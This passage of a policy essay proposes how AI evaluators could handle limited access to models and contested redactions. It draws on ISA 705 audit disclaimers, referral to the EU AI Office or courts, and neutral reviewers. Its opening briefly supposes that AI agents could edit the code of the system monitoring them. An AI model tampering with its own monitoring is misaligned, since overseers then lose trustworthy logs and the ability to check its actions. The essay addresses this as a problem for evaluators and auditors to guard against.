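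The proportion of missing records doesn't always determine whether the auditor should disclaim an opinion. If agents in the small office tool could edit the monitoring system's code, the missing 4% might make every other log unreliable, and the auditor should disclaim an opinion there too.

ISA 705 also sets out the steps an auditor takes when management limits the audit. The auditor first asks management to remove the limit, then tells the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the gap could be pervasive, the auditor should resign where the law allows and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Telling the board is a useful addition to the AI sequence, because directors may not know what their staff have refused. The Forum's letter also calls for evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with boards.

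Two other auditing rules would help. Auditors normally can't accept a job if they know that management's limits will force them to disclaim an opinion, so an AI auditor would have to raise the problem before signing. After disclaiming an opinion on the accounts as a whole, an auditor also can't approve individual parts in the same report. For AI audits, this second rule would stop a developer from quoting a favourable sentence from a report that reached no conclusion.

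In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Under the ISA rule, an auditor asked about that configuration would have had to disclaim an opinion. This would mean that the institute had no basis for reassuring anyone, not that the model was dangerous.

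Most AI evaluators can avoid a disclaimer by answering a narrower question, as METR did when it left out OpenAI's safeguards. Narrowing the question is often sensible, but readers may not notice the change. A disclaimer also has little effect unless someone requires an opinion. American securities regulators don't accept accounts with a disclaimer, but an AI developer could still release its model after receiving one.

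### Taking the dispute to a regulator or court

A referral is useful only if the recipient has the power to act on it. In the European Union, the AI Office can order a developer to provide access. While the detailed rules were still in draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that spelling out these powers would reduce the risk of long legal battles over them. Under the AI Act, businesses that build on a model have a right to complain to the Office about its developer, and a scientific panel can alert the Office to serious risks. Evaluators have no such right, so they would have to write to the Office informally or persuade the panel to issue an alert.

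METR also receives a small part of its income from a contract to advise the AI Office. If METR reported a developer to the Office, the developer could point out that the Office was paying METR. METR should disclose the contract in any such complaint, although the contract wouldn't make the complaint wrong.

In the United States, an evaluator could approach a state attorney general, though its confidentiality agreement may prevent it from handing over documents without a subpoena. It could also sue the developer for breach of contract. Damages would be small, since receiving logs late causes the evaluator little financial loss, so it would have to persuade a judge to order access.

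### Who could rule on a contested redaction

A dispute over publication is easier to settle than one over access, because the evaluator already has the material and both sides know which words they disagree about. For example, Anthropic defended the redactions to METR's November study of the company on commercial and safety grounds. The Forum's letter allows redactions for intellectual property and public safety, so Anthropic could have accepted the letter's conditions and made many of the same cuts. The disagreement would then be about whether these interests were "critical", which Anthropic currently decides.

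A neutral reviewer with the same duty of secrecy as the evaluator could decide instead. METR did something similar when it examined the passages Anthropic had cut from the company's own sabotage report. Another expert could do the same for METR's study. The reviewer would read each disputed passage with a short argument from each side, then decide whether to publish it, replace it with a summary, delay it until a fixed date or leave it out.

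The US government has a body like this for state secrets. If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who asked for it can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members are senior officials with access to the secrets. The panel has released at least part of most of the documents it has ruled on, even though its members come from the departments that keep the secrets. This suggests that organisations withhold more than they need to when nobody checks.

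A regulator could rule with more authority, but officials at the AI Office must themselves protect trade secrets, and their job is to decide whether a company has broken the law, not whether a paragraph in a private report should be published. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards. Such a body might suit the task better, although they propose it mainly to hold auditors to account.

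Courts have the strongest powers and useful methods. In American cases about government records, judges can require an agency to list each document it has withheld and justify withholding it, and they can read disputed pages in private. But an evaluator whose contract lets the developer redact any non-public information has probably given up the right it would need to win in court.

| | Likely time | Power to order publication | Main weakness |
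|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer | Days or weeks | If both sides agreed to it in advance | Few experts have no ties to either side |
| Regulator | Weeks or months | Depends on the law | Has its own duties of secrecy, and governments may press it |
| Court | Months or years | Yes, if the evaluator has a legal right to publish | Slow, and contracts often remove the right |

It seems best to take disputes to a neutral reviewer first, mainly because a ruling that takes a year would come too late to inform anyone about the model. The agreement should name the reviewer, or a way to choose one, before any dispute arises. It could also make the reviewer an arbitrator, since courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' decisions without rehearing the case. Developers may object that this exposes their secrets to one more person. That is a real risk, but a small one compared with giving six METR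 employees access to most of the company.

While a dispute is pending, the evaluator could publish the rest of the report and mark the disputed passages with the date a decision is due. The reviewer could later publish how many redactions each developer requested and how many were upheld. Readers would then have reason to trust the next redaction less from a company that had lost nine disputes out of ten than from one that had lost one out of ten.
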